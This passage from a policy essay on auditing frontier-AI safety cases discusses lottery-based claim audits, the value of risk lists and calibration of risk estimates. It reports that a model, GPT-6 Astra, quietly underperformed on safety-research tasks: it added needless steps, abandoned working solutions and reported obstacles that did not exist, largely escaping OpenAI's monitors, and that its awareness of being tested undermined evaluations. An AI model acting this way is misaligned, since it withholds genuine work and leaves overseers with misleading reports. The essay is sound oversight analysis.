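Choosing which claims to audit by lottery is probably the most useful of these methods. Suppose a safety case has 40 important claims and the auditor has time to examine ten thoroughly. If the developer knows in advance which ten, it can put all its effort into them. If the auditor draws them at random after receiving the case, a developer with one unsupported claim has a 25% chance of being caught, and a developer with five has about a 78% chance.

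Any deterrent effect depends on the consequences for the developer. The maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so a 25% chance of paying it costs a developer $250,000 on average. That is less than the estimated price of even the most limited audit, and a weak argument may not be a violation. Damage to the company's reputation might matter more, but only if the auditor publishes the result.

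A simple lottery also gives every claim the same chance of being audited, so it would skip the claim about biological weapons three times out of four. An auditor should examine the claims with the worst possible consequences every time and choose randomly among the rest. Navaie's proposal partly allows this, since journals and funders could select a larger fraction of the claims used to justify deploying a system.

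Nobody has yet shown that the seven mechanisms reduce gaming. Two coders agreed on 83% of the 24 scores they both gave. This suggests that people can apply the rubric consistently, but it doesn't show how researchers would behave once their funding depended on the rubric. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs trials, and accepts that a well-resourced organisation could produce convincing but hollow documents. A random check would catch only those the checker could recognise as hollow.

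Auditors can also keep some of their methods secret, such as the exact test questions, the sample of records and the names of the staff to interview, whereas a legal duty has to be public so that companies can know what the law requires. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be able to set their own metrics instead of only validating the ones the company chose, which would have prevented some of the problems with the platform audits.

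### A problem that staff noticed first

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that their new model, GPT-6 Astra, was strangely bad at safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project, on measuring sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

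OpenAI then tested Astra on pairs of coding tasks, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The tasks in each pair had the same technical content, but their names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16% when it did not. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

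The obvious explanation is that Astra was refusing some of the tasks, but this accounted for little of the gap:

| Runs that OpenAI excluded | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the model's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where its reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

More than three-quarters of the gap remained after OpenAI removed every run in which the model openly refused or wrote down a decision to hold back. A monitor that looked only for such decisions would have missed most of the problem. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions researchers had complained about.

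OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, since many safety research tasks involve work such as training a model to evade monitoring. Telling Astra to be careful made the performance gap on these tasks 50% larger. The gap also grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards some outputs over others, but OpenAI did not establish the cause. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes AI safety researcher Neel Nanda's reply that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help.

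The definition of catastrophic risk in the three US states almost certainly would not have led an auditor to look for this, because doing research badly is far removed from 50 deaths in one incident. Their framework topic on a company's internal use of its models is closer, since it includes the risk that a model gets around oversight. But Astra was mostly doing poor work without admitting it, and an auditor could reasonably have spent a week asking about oversight without discovering that.

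The EU Code fits better, because its definition of deception is broad enough to cover a model that reports imaginary obstacles. But the definition gives no guidance on how to find such a model. An auditor who saw "deception" on the list would probably have checked whether the model hid dangerous abilities during tests. Few would have thought to compare its everyday work on two kinds of research.

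Specialists already knew about this danger. According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, had been worried for some time that models might sabotage safety research. METR had raised the subject with Anthropic in its 2025 review. But nobody had put the danger on a legal list, so whoever maintains such a list should regularly ask specialists what they are worried about.

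An auditor could also have learned about this problem by asking OpenAI's staff an open question, such as "What has this model done recently that surprised you?" Such conversations would have been more useful than rereading the list. Once a problem like this is known, a regulator can add a specific sub-issue requiring the model to work as well on safety tasks as on comparable tasks, or to say openly that it will not. The matched tasks already provide a way to test this.

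If a developer uses a model to build its safety tests and the model quietly does the work badly, the tests may miss a danger. An auditor who discovers this would need to recheck other parts of the safety case, including claims about cyberattacks or weapons that had seemed unrelated.

### When nobody knows enough

Open-ended questions and independent searches help when someone could find the hazard. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that frontier developers understand their systems too poorly to rely on anyone being able to do so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, published the essay in 2025, but the views are the three writers' own.

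In a review of five companies' frameworks, several concentrated on identifying particular risks instead of estimating the total. A company should also estimate the chance that it failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous ability, or could not protect against one, and then the risk that remains after all its safeguards. None of the five frameworks had a process for producing these estimates.

Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic's policy at the time left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because persuasion was not well enough understood. The same policy promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood risk should still be included, with a very uncertain estimate. They add that the case has to cover all the unevaluated threats together. If 30 threats each had an independent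 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3%.

They also criticise how companies describe their tests. A framework might describe safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, when the safeguards can only apply to models that the company has assessed as posing them. Mentioning the assessment reminds readers that it can be wrong, and an auditor could usefully make the same correction throughout a safety case.

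An obvious objection is that any numbers would be guesses. Experts often misjudge how uncertain they should be, even in established fields such as soil engineering, where they know much more about their subject than AI developers know about their models. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%.

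Collman and colleagues welcome disputes over the numbers, because people can challenge an estimate only if it is stated. This seems right for the developer, which can't decide whether to go ahead without assuming something about the risk. It is less convincing as a reason for an auditor to endorse a figure. The auditor could check how the developer arrived at its estimate and whether the range is wide enough, without certifying that the estimate is correct.

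Some of the criticism is out of date. Anthropic now publishes an overall judgement of the risk from its models, which none of the five frameworks required. But METR's reviewers did not find the argument for that judgement convincing, so the underlying complaint about confidence still applies.

An auditor can say useful things even when nobody knows how to measure a risk. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and, according to the newsletter Transformer, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made those tests "somewhat useless". That conclusion gives readers a reason not to treat good results on the tests as reassurance. An auditor could also report that a company's evidence cannot support its conclusion, explain what method or experiment is needed, and list the risks that nobody has examined.

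Because the burden of proof is on the developer, the right verdict in such a situation is "not shown". But every frontier developer might receive that verdict on loss of control. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether to allow the systems anyway, as auditors have no authority to make that decision.

### Why lists are still worth having

The fault-tree experiment is also evidence in favor of lists. People who saw an ignition branch attributed 14% of delays to it, while people who did not see it mostly failed to allow for it. Adding a sub-issue to a list takes little effort and makes every developer and auditor think about it at least once.

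A list also sets a minimum. Anthropic left persuasion out because it considered the subject too poorly understood, and nothing prevented it from doing so. A signatory to the EU Code must assess harmful manipulation whether or not the science is mature, though it may do so badly.

Omissions are easier to see in a list than in prose. A reader can finish a well-written 200-page safety case without noticing that it never mentions self-replication, but will probably notice an empty row in a table. The empty row also gives the auditor a specific question to ask and makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody raised the subject.

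Common lists make it possible to compare developers. If every company had to report how well its models do on matched safety and capability tasks, a regulator could see whether Astra was unusual or whether the whole industry had the problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports, which would make such comparisons easier. The comparisons would be fair only if the auditors had similar access and used the same version of the list. Otherwise, a company that let its auditor look more closely would tend to look worse.

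Lists can also preserve what people learn from accidents. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies separate "known" risks, which they have documented and either accepted or planned for, from "unknown" ones. Investigators of accidents and near misses try to move risks from the second group to the first. A well-maintained list of AI sub-issues could make risks found at one company known to others, so the next developer's auditor would check for Astra's problem without having to rediscover it.

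Many failures involve steps that people already know they should take. The surgeons in the eight hospitals knew that they should give antibiotics on time and operate on the correct side of the body. Safety engineers know that a safety case should describe the system and define the harm it rules out, yet Google DeepMind's scheming case did neither. A short list would have been enough to prompt both.
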